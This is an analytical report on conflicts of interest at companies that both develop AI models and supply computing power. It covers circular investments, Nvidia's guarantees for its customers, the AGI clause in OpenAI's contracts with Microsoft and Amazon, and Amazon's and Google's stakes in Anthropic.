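# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Also Supply Computing Power, and the Disclosure of Progress Claims

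## Companies that build AI models and sell computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes more chips for as long as it stays in use. These chips and the data centers that house them are usually called *compute*. A *developer* is a company that trains its own AI models. A *compute provider* is a company that sells or rents compute to others, such as a cloud company. Some well-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the compute they use. Several of the largest technology companies are both developers and compute providers, and this report calls them *dual-role companies*.

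Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. Microsoft rents out computing power through Azure and trains a family of models called MAI. Amazon, the largest cloud company, trains one called Nova. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok model, in February 2026 and now rents computing power to rival AI developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on and now also releases its own models, called Nemotron, which anyone may download. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers of open models publish them, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves as a bank for central banks, divide the AI industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure,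 data tools, models and applications. They found large American firms such as Nvidia and Apple active in all five, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*.

Some companies, called *investor-suppliers*, own part of an AI developer and also sell it compute. Microsoft and Amazon are investor-suppliers to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investor-suppliers to Anthropic. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, which runs its models largely on Nvidia's chips. When one of these companies comments on how quickly AI is improving, it may be speaking at once as a developer promoting a model, a supplier selling capacity and a shareholder.

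### Conflicts of interest and misreporting

A *progress claim* is a public or contractual statement about what an AI model can do, how efficiently its developer made it, or how fast such models are improving. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see the training run, its cost, or unreleased models, so they have to rely on what the developer says about them.

A *conflict of interest* exists when someone whom others rely on for a true statement gains by saying one thing rather than another. A roofer who inspects a roof for free and then quotes for replacing it has a conflict of interest, though the roof may well be leaking. Anyone can establish the conflict from the roofer's position alone, but checking whether the report is accurate requires inspecting the roof.

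Establishing misreporting takes more than establishing a conflict of interest. It requires a claim definite enough to be false and evidence that the facts differ from it. Many progress claims are too vague for any evidence to refute, such as a statement that AI has reached a turning point. Where the claim is definite, the evidence may show misreporting, a critic with partial evidence may allege it, or people outside the company may simply be unable to rule it out. These are very different findings, and commentary on the AI industry often treats misreporting that can't be ruled out as if it had been shown.

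A developer can also mislead readers by publishing only true statements. Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. A developer that ran twenty benchmarks and published only the six on which its model came first would mislead most of its readers. An *audit*, in which someone other than the party making a claim checks it against evidence the public cannot see, could catch this kind of selection, which readers could not detect from the announcement alone.

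### What a progress claim can earn

A progress claim can benefit a dual-role company financially in four ways, the most obvious being sales. If customers believe that next year's models will do far more than this year's, they reserve more compute, and reserve it sooner, because they fear it will run out. The claim doesn't have to be about the company's own model, because a compute provider gains when any model that runs on its machines improves. A general statement that AI is advancing quickly therefore helps it about as much as praise for its own model. Claims about efficiency are the exception, since news that a good model took little compute to make can hurt a chip seller. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply.

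Owning shares in a developer can also create a conflict of interest for a supplier. Under US accounting rules, a company carries listed shares at their market price, but it typically carries shares in a private company at cost until a new transaction in the same or similar shares sets a new price. When a private developer raises money at a higher valuation, its existing shareholders can therefore book a gain without selling anything. A supplier that has invested in a developer and helps to raise expectations of AI before a funding round may increase its own reported profit for that quarter.

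Contracts can tie payments directly to progress. An investor owes a *milestone payment* only after a stated condition is met, and in AI that condition is sometimes a level of capability. The most discussed level is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, though contracts have defined it differently. Under such a contract, the claim that AI has reached the level triggers the payment, so whoever has the right to make that claim has some control over when the investor pays.

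The last gain is bargaining power. Suppose a cloud company relies on one developer for the model in its products, and the contract is coming up for renewal. If the cloud company announces that its own model is nearly as good, and people believe it, the renewal price falls, even if the company never meant to switch. The developer can gain bargaining power in the same way by praising another supplier's chips.

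All of these favor larger claims of progress, but companies can also gain financially from smaller ones. A company that expects regulators to base rules on capability has reason to describe its models' capabilities as modest. A company with a real lead may prefer that rivals not know a method works, since knowing that something is possible often makes it much easier to copy. A partner whose contractual access to a developer's technology ends at AGI, as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's once would have, benefits the longer AGI takes to arrive. A supplier that also invests in a developer benefits from a low share price when it is about to buy more shares.

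Readers cannot tell from a conflict of interest alone which way a claim is likely to be biased. The same company can overstate progress to its customers and understate it to a legislative committee. To judge the likely direction, readers need to know when the claim was made, who its audience was and which contracts were in force at the time, but most of those contracts are private.

### How common the overlap is

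A *circular investment* is an investment between two companies that also trade with each other. The best count of these investments comes from *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), by five BIS economists writing in a personal capacity. They started with 1,246 AI firms, took the firms' equity and debt deals from the PitchBook database, matched them with FactSet's records of who supplies whom, and checked by hand for missing links. They found 972 investment relationships, formed between 2021 and 2025, in which both the investor and the target were AI firms.

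An investment relationship was counted as circular if the two firms were also supplier and customer, in either direction, at any point in the same five years. A supplier can invest in its customer, so that investment and goods flow the same way; a customer can invest in its supplier, so that they flow in opposite directions; or two firms can sell to each other while one also invests in the other. In 64 percent of cases, the investor was the supplier. This form matters most for progress claims because the investor gains twice if the customer's prospects look good.

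Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of all AI-to-AI deals by number and 46.4 percent by value. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average AI-to-AI deal without a trading link, assuming that deals of undisclosed size resemble the rest. Overlap between finance and trade is uncommon in AI-to-AI deals overall but close to the norm in the largest ones. Frost and colleagues also found that 55.2 percent of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, while 28.7 percent of what AI firms invested went to other AI firms.

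The figures by value need care because PitchBook records the full disclosed size of a funding round, not what each investor put in. If ten investors put $10 billion into a developer, and $300 million of that comes from a chip company that supplies the developer, the whole $10 billion counts as circular. Large rounds tend to have many investors, so they are more likely to include a supplier, and this must explain some of the gap between 16.1 and 46.4 percent. The same convention inflates the 55.2 percent, which is better read as the share of money raised in rounds that included an AI firm. In *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on circular deals, Lee (2026) put it in the headline as the share of investment that circulates within the industry, but the data cannot support that reading.

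Other errors lead the study to undercount circular deals. If both parties kept a supply contract private and the hand checks did not find it, the study counts a circular deal as an ordinary one. The study period also ends in 2025, before some very large transactions. And a guarantee, in which a supplier promises to cover its customer's debts, is neither equity nor debt when the parties sign it, so a database of equity and debt deals will tend to miss it.

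Timing is another problem with the definition. A developer that bought a little cloud storage in 2021 and accepted investment from the same cloud company in 2025 meets it, even though the developer may have spent none of that investment on the cloud company's products. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this and note that press accounts usually apply a narrower test, under which the financing deal must itself include a purchase commitment. Counts based on that test show a few very large deals. The International Monetary Fund attributed $1.4 trillion of circular orders to 14 deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*.

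Frost and colleagues draw on the economics of trade credit to offer a benign explanation for why a supplier would finance its own customer. A supplier can see how heavily the customer uses what it buys and how fast the customer's business is growing. Banks and outside investors cannot see this, so they may refuse a sound borrower or charge it too much, and the supplier can lend where they would not. When a customer invests in its supplier, it may be securing an input it cannot do without. On this account, circular investment is to be expected in a young industry where chips are scarce and firms are hard to value.

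A chip company may have a better view of an AI developer than outsiders do, but its investment is weaker evidence that the developer is sound than one from an investor that sells it nothing, because the chip company also earns a margin on its sales. For example, a supplier with a gross margin of 75 percent, which Nvidia reported for the quarter to July 2026, might lend a customer $100 to buy chips that cost $25 to make. If the customer later fails and repays only $40, the supplier is still $15 ahead, while a bank that made the same loan would lose $60. This assumes that the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. While demand exceeds supply, the supplier could have sold them to someone else for $100, so a bad loan costs it as much as it costs the bank. The supplier's investment therefore becomes weaker evidence when demand falls, which is when good evidence would be most useful.

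Frost and colleagues present the efficiency argument but also warn that circular investments carry macroeconomic risks and increase opacity. According to Lee, the precedent they cite is the telecommunications boom around 2000, when equipment makers lent telephone companies the money to buy their equipment. In December 2025, Nikolas Speer, the head of banking supervision at Germany's regulator BaFin, called the connections between AI firms "hard to see into from the outside" (PYMNTS, *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*). The BIS returned to the subject in its June 2026 annual report. According to Quartz (2026), it said that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

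A supplier is a good lender because it knows things about its customer that others do not. Because others lack this information, they cannot check what the supplier tells them about the customer.

### Nvidia and the customers it finances

Nvidia shows how this works in practice, in part because a listed company has to report a good deal of it. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centers. It also holds a very large portfolio of shares in other companies. Lee took the figures from Nvidia's quarterly filings with the US securities regulator:

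| Nvidia's shareholdings | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | $22.3 billion | $51.2 billion |
| Listed companies | $12.9 billion | $42.8 billion |
| Total | $35.1 billion | $93.9 billion |

The total value of Nvidia's holdings in these companies grew 2.7-fold in six months and came close to a full quarter's revenue. A 10 percent fall in that value would have cost Nvidia more than $9 billion. The balances combine new purchases with price rises in shares Nvidia already held, so they do not show how much new money it invested in its customers. Some companies in the portfolio may also not be customers.

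The table omits Nvidia's largest single act of support for a customer. In August 2026 Nvidia entered into guarantees for a data center campus in Ohio that SB Energy, an affiliate of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build for OpenAI to rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave the main terms in a statement that Jon Peddie Research reproduced. The campus will draw about 4.25 gigawatts and, with limited exceptions, house only Nvidia's equipment. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia's obligations are capped at $105 billion in total and take effect in stages as buildings become ready for service, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins early in 2028.

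SB Energy, the landlord, has to commit enormous sums to land, power supply and the "shell" (the building without its computers), and it recovers them only if its tenant, OpenAI, pays rent for 20 years. OpenAI is a young company, so lenders may doubt that it will. Nvidia's promise addresses this doubt by covering "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", according to the terms quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The amount at risk declines over the 20 years. It includes power and transmission costs as well as the data center, according to the contract summary in The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. In return, Nvidia gets a site that will buy almost entirely from Nvidia. It has made smaller promises of the same kind for other cloud partners, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion.

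Lee describes a circular flow of money. SoftBank sold bonds in September to raise the last $10 billion of its promised investment in OpenAI, and sent the money on 1 October 2026. OpenAI spends its capital on rent, which goes to a SoftBank affiliate, and on chips from Nvidia, which guarantees the rent and owns shares in OpenAI. Lee's account of who owes what to whom is fair, but money is not yet circulating through the Ohio part of the arrangement, because no building there will be ready before 2028.

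Investors plainly thought the guarantee mattered. Press reports of it in July raised the price of five-year insurance against an Nvidia default from 40 to 82 basis points, or from $40,000 to $82,000 a year on $10 million of debt, according to a fund manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. This was one market's reaction to one piece of news, and the price remained low, but it doubled because of information that Nvidia had not yet put in a filing.

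In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Agentic AI has arrived" and that these systems, which carry out multi-step tasks, were "generating real value". Three months later, Nvidia quoted him as saying that the tokens AI produces (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) were "productive and profitable", and that "Now, compute is revenue". He added that a single lab had driven the buildout a year earlier, but that there was now "a golden age of new AI labs".

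These are progress claims, and Nvidia gains from them in nearly every way a supplier can. If buyers accept that compute is revenue, they order more. Nvidia needs those orders because it has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its results. If investors accept it, the developers in Nvidia's portfolio are worth more and can raise money more easily, which makes them less likely to default on any leases Nvidia has guaranteed.

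None of this is evidence that Huang was wrong. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, which is hard to explain if the public has no use for the product. But the revenue is imperfect evidence of demand, because some of it comes from companies that buy with help from Nvidia's own capital or credit, and Nvidia's sales figures do not separate those purchases from the rest. Determining whether tokens are profitable would require the customers' accounts, and many of the customers are private companies. Misreporting is only a possibility here, since nobody has shown it, and the claims are vague enough that it would be hard to show.

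The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described the general pattern in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of that report, Fed staff observed that makers of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, often guarantee the resale value of chips that a smaller company buys with a loan and pledges as security for it. The chipmakers and large cloud companies behind such loans usually take shares in the borrower too, and the staff called this combination of credit support and share ownership circular financing. They inferred that the large companies may have much more to lose in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. One can add that a chipmaker that has guaranteed the resale value of last year's chips has a new reason to say that old chips stay useful, which conflicts with its usual interest in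 saying that new chips make them obsolete.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed also totaled commitments that do not count as debt. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start. They also had more than $2 trillion in guarantees of resale value and in "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Such arrangements let strong companies support weaker ones "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger ones. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech that this kind of opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides."

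The $3 trillion is an undiscounted maximum that the Fed called not directly comparable with debt, and it does not measure circular financing. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it consists of their own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent. Four percent of $3 trillion is about $120 billion, not much more than the cap on Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio.

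## OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, and payments tied to AI progress

Nvidia gains from general optimism about AI, through orders and share prices. Under OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, a specific claim about OpenAI's progress could trigger a payment or end rights. Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Amazon would owe OpenAI $35 billion once OpenAI met a certain milestone. Amazon blacked out that milestone in the copy of the contract it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

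### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said it needed a great deal of money for compute but did not want to become a product company to earn it, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This implied that anything that counted as AGI fell outside the license. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's later announcements. The only public definition in 2019 was in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison points out that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

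Under the 2019 wording, declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it and Microsoft had an incentive to deny it. The conflict was remote at the time, since no AI system came near the charter's definition of AGI and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money.

By 2023 the contract defined AGI more concretely, but the public learned of the definition only in December 2024, when the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, AGI under the contract required systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI had capped what these investors, including Microsoft, could earn, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay them all in full.

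This favored Microsoft. Under the charter's wording, OpenAI could have used test results to argue that it had achieved AGI, but now it would have to rely on its business prospects, and it was losing money. The definition still left room for dispute, because a system can be capable of generating $100 billion long before anyone has earned it. OpenAI could have offered its own profit forecasts as evidence. Microsoft would have had difficulty objecting, because it was a shareholder that wanted other investors to believe such forecasts, even though it would benefit as a licensee if they were wrong. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in those years, so the prices it charged for compute affected how soon OpenAI could become profitable.

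Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, while OpenAI was becoming a for-profit business. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would remain the only cloud offering OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would last until AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration.

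OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, which would have let it sell through any cloud, and Microsoft still stood to gain from a denial. Rival cloud companies now had an interest too, since a verified declaration would have ended Azure's exclusivity. The 2030 date limited how much Microsoft could lose in research rights. It would have lost three years of access to OpenAI's methods if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, but only one year if the panel had done so at the end of 2029.

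The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but under the published wording it began work only after OpenAI had made a declaration. If OpenAI had reached AGI and preferred not to say so, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, nothing in that wording allowed Microsoft or the panel to raise the matter.

### What the companies published about the panel

In the October announcement, the companies established who would make the declaration, who would check it and what would follow. In the passages Willison quotes, they do not say who would sit on the panel, who would appoint and pay its members, what evidence it would see, what standard it would apply or whether the losing side could appeal.

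The standard matters most because it determines who would count as an expert. A panel applying the charter's definition would need people who can judge how well a system does many kinds of work. If the $100 billion definition was still in force, the panel would mostly have needed accountants and market analysts. A joint statement of 27 February 2026 confirmed that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but did not give the definition.

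The panel would also have had difficulty getting evidence. Nearly all the relevant material, including unreleased models, internal test results and forecasts, belonged to OpenAI, which was asking the panel to confirm its claim. A panel that saw only what OpenAI chose to submit could have checked whether the submission supported the claim, but not whether OpenAI had left out tests its model failed. To find those failures, the panel would have needed the right to run its own tests. With so much money at stake, the losing side would probably have gone to court whether or not the contract provided for an appeal.

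The companies issued their February statement on the day that OpenAI and Amazon announced their deal. It let Microsoft assure its shareholders that Amazon had not taken anything Microsoft was counting on, and let OpenAI assure its new investors that its most important existing contract was intact. By then, OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), a note for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft. OpenAI could pay for those orders only if its models kept improving and customers kept buying them. Microsoft therefore had a financial interest in fast progress that never quite met the contract's definition of AGI.

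### The April 2026 amendment

Two months later the companies changed the agreement again. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

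Willison and Foley both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are plainly right about the payments, and the end of exclusivity removed most of the clause's other effects. But the announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October terms, that access would end early if the panel verified AGI, so the panel may still need to decide whether AGI has been reached.

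The payments no longer give either company a reason to say that AGI has or hasn't arrived. OpenAI's revenue determines how quickly the payments reach the cap. Revenue is much easier to check than whether AGI has arrived, at least for the two companies, though the announcement gives neither the percentage nor the cap.

The day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, Amazon said it would be able to offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. The head of its cloud unit said customers had been asking for them "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). A verified declaration of AGI would also have allowed Amazon to offer the models. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to give up in April, so the panel had evidently not verified one by then.

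### Leverage or mutual harm

One view is that the clause gave OpenAI leverage, because OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI and Microsoft would make concessions to avoid it. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the extreme case, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and cuts ties with them, leaving them no legal recourse. Another view is that the clause was too vague to be worth much to either company and made planning harder for both.

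Uncertainty about when a right will end harms both sides only if it changes what they or their investors do. Suppose Microsoft's rights are worth $10 billion a year to it for five years, and both companies see a 20 percent chance that a declaration will end them after two. Microsoft's expected loss is 20 percent of $30 billion, or $6 billion. If OpenAI could sell the same rights elsewhere for the same price, its expected gain is also $6 billion. The clause then shifts expected value from Microsoft to OpenAI, as the leverage view would predict. Both companies could lose if, for example, Microsoft holds back from building products on models it may lose, or new investors in OpenAI demand a discount because they can't tell how much of its revenue it will keep.

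To have leverage, OpenAI also had to be able to carry out its threat to make a declaration. This was difficult under the profit definition because OpenAI was losing money, and after October 2025 the panel could have rejected the declaration. Even a successful declaration would have antagonized OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its main shareholders. Any leverage was probably modest and would have shrunk as 2030 approached.

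The history of the negotiations doesn't settle the matter, because the companies always traded several things at once. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business and allowed OpenAI to develop products with other companies. According to GeekWire, OpenAI committed in exchange to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so leverage may not be the only explanation for Microsoft's concessions. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap, while OpenAI gave up any prospect that AGI would end its payments. OpenAI may have been trading away the last of its leverage. But Microsoft had also considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, and the amendment may have been a way to settle that dispute. Analysts whom Foley quotes also cited regulators' worries about customers locked in to Microsoft and Microsoft's wish to depend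 less on OpenAI.

The direction of the changes is more informative. The companies went from a bare reference to AGI to a sum of profit, then to a panel with a fixed end date for some rights, and finally to payments that don't depend on technical progress. If they had thought the vagueness was harmless, they would have had little reason to keep reducing it. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the last change, which matches what the two companies did, even though most corporate announcements make similar claims. On balance, the view that vagueness harmed both companies explains the history better, though leverage may account for some of what OpenAI received along the way.

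### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing US companies use to report major events, describes the terms of the second part. Amazon could buy any or all of the remaining shares at any time, but it would have to buy all of them once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever happened first. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

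Amazon also filed the contract, a letter agreement titled Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), with several passages blacked out:

| Term in the contract | What the filed copy shows | What Amazon redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory Funding Event | OpenAI gives notice within two business days, and Amazon buys all remaining shares five business days after receiving it | What the event is, and the end of the sentence that obliges Amazon to buy |
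| Specified Event | OpenAI has to report it promptly, and in some cases it can end the commitment 12 months after a listing | What the event is, what ends it and how it affects Amazon's duty to buy |
| Commercial agreements | Amazon's duty to buy depends on two conditions under this heading | Both conditions |
| Material Breach | The contract defines the term | The definition |

Under the visible text, OpenAI is responsible for announcing the milestone that obliges Amazon to pay it, and no outside verifier is named. The redacted definition of the milestone could contain a test or name a verifier. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must certify that certain statements in the contract are true and that the company has kept its promises, but the visible text does not extend this certificate to the milestone. Disputes over a notice would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery. The contract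 caps damages at the unpaid part of Amazon's commitment, except in cases of intentional fraud or willful misconduct, so OpenAI would risk more by knowingly sending a false notice than by making an honest mistake.

Amazon stated on the exhibit that the omitted information was "not material". The omitted condition determines whether a $35 billion payment is made, but that sum is only a little over 1 percent of Amazon's market value of about $2.8 trillion. The SEC's redaction rules are designed around what Amazon's investors need, although other people might learn a good deal about OpenAI's progress from the milestone.

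### The reported AGI condition

Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and noted that the terms were still under negotiation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The filings confirm the part about going public but not the part about AGI, a term that does not appear in the visible text of the contract.

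Reports after the signing continued to describe a technological condition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called the alternative to a listing a "technological milestone". This makes it more likely that the condition was related to the capabilities of OpenAI's models, but later reporters may have been relying on the same early account. Even if the negotiators discussed AGI, they may have replaced it by the end with something measurable, such as a benchmark score or a revenue figure.

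Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. The remark is also compatible with the reported condition, because Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have done, while the reported condition would have made a payment due at AGI.

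### How Amazon came to pay

Amazon has since paid the whole $35 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, drawing on Amazon's filing of 31 July 2026, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not specify why it had made the remaining investment, so the reports of the payment did not clarify the milestone.

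The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition and that Amazon chose to pay anyway, according to 张's Chinese summary, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People with knowledge of the matter said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services.

The filed terms offer some support for the view that Amazon bought the shares by choice. In a voluntary purchase, Amazon could buy "all or any portion" of the shares, but a Mandatory Funding Event required it to buy all that remained. Amazon bought some in one quarter and the rest in the next, which looks more like a voluntary purchase. This isn't conclusive, because the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted Amazon to buy only some of the shares, and OpenAI could have met the milestone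 after Amazon voluntarily bought the first batch.

The contract fixed both the number of shares, 50,895,254, and the total price, which works out at about $687.69 a share, so Amazon had the right to buy at that price for up to nearly three years. A buyer with such a right usually does better to wait, since it can still buy at the old price if the shares rise and may be able to avoid buying if they fall. Amazon nevertheless paid early. A listing would have forced it to buy within weeks, so waiting was worth little if it expected one soon.

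As a supplier, Amazon also had an interest in OpenAI receiving the additional $35 billion, because the money would help OpenAI pay its cloud bills. On the day Amazon made the share commitment, OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two arrangements were also legally connected, because the share commitment would have ended if the companies' collaboration agreement did. Amazon took on technical obligations under the expanded cloud contract too. Amazon (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that these were "related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not give the targets.

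If the Financial Times account is right, no claim about AI progress triggered the payment, so OpenAI had no claim to misreport. The contract still created a conflict of interest while it was in force, because OpenAI could have collected $35 billion by announcing that it had met the milestone.

Amazon had less reason than Microsoft to resist such an announcement. Microsoft would have lost exclusive rights if OpenAI declared AGI too early, so it had a strong incentive to examine the evidence. Amazon would have received shares at the agreed price of $687.69 each and a better-funded customer for its chips. A false notice would have hurt Amazon mainly if the shares were worth less than that when it had to buy them. Outsiders therefore can't assume that Amazon would have checked the claim carefully just because it was about to pay $35 billion.

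### Three ways to settle a claim of progress

The simplest way to settle a contractual claim of progress is to accept the developer's word. This is quick and cheap, and the developer knows its own models best, but it is also the arrangement most exposed to a conflict of interest. The other party can sue, but a court needs a definition to apply, and a judge would struggle to decide whether a system outperforms people at "most" valuable work. Accepting the developer's word is tolerable when the claim is precise, a false claim would harm the other party, and lying carries a heavy penalty. The visible part of Amazon's contract includes such a penalty, but the redactions make it impossible to tell whether the claim was precise.

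An expert panel can examine evidence that a developer will not publish, and its members need not have a stake in the answer. It is the only one of these methods that could settle a question as broad as AGI on its merits. But the panel needs a standard, access to the models, and members whom neither side has chosen for their known opinions. If only the developer can refer a question to the panel, the panel will never examine a claim that the developer would rather not make. Letting either party refer questions would be a simple fix, but a party that stood to gain from a particular answer might refer the same question repeatedly, so the contract would have to limit referrals.

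The parties can also avoid the technical question by using something measurable, such as profit, a stock market listing or a date, though some of these are much easier to manipulate than others. Auditors can check a company's earned profits but not its "ability to generate" them, and even earned profits depend on choices such as how much to spend on training the next model. Nobody can fake a listing, which is public, but the developer chooses when to attempt it, and investors' interest will depend partly on what the developer has told them about its progress. Amazon's later financing for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, which both companies can measure. A date is the hardest to manipulate and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate or conceal what a model can do.

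A measurable trigger may no longer match what the parties cared about. A developer could build AGI and make little money because rivals had built it too, or earn $100 billion from systems that fall well short of it. OpenAI's original license kept AGI out of its commercial arrangements, in keeping with its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI gives up that exclusion by agreeing to payments that run through 2030 regardless of progress. An investor who pays on a fixed date also loses the protection a milestone was meant to provide against financing a developer whose technology has stalled.

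Tying a payment to a date or an audited figure is usually better, because the parties can price the risk of slow progress into the deal and then have nothing to argue about. A panel makes more sense when the consequence should depend on capability, as when a developer wants to withhold a powerful system from commercial use. Relying on the claimant's word is hard to justify for either purpose when billions of dollars are at stake.

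## Amazon and Google as shareholders in and suppliers to Anthropic

Amazon and Google each own more than an eighth of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They also sell it compute, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and train competing models, Nova and Gemini. Outsiders knew few of the terms until Anthropic prepared to list its shares in the autumn of 2026. Court documents had revealed in 2025 that Google owned 14 percent, could not go above 15 percent and had no votes or board seats (DatacenterDynamics, *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*). Amazon published no percentage, but in June 2026 Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported estimates of its stake in the mid to high teens of percent.

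Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company needs before selling shares to the US public, on 26 October 2026. It amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and its shares began trading on 19 November. An S-1 is stronger evidence than a press release because investors can sue over false statements in it. But the third-quarter accounts are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC does not vouch for the document's accuracy. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the attached contracts, including chip prices and the conditions on some of its funding, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

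### Investments and spending commitments

The stakes in the table below come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The spending commitments come from the amended S-1 of 2 November, as summarized in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Term | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
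| Money invested | About $18 billion (30 June 2026) | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing (19 November 2026) |
| Conditional funding | $15 billion left of a $20 billion facility (30 June 2026), which depends on delivery of compute | Up to $30 billion (April 2026), which Google can make depend on revenue targets |
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6 percent (19 November 2026) | 13.4 percent (19 November 2026) |
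| Value at the listing price of $83 a share | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending (2 November 2026) | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

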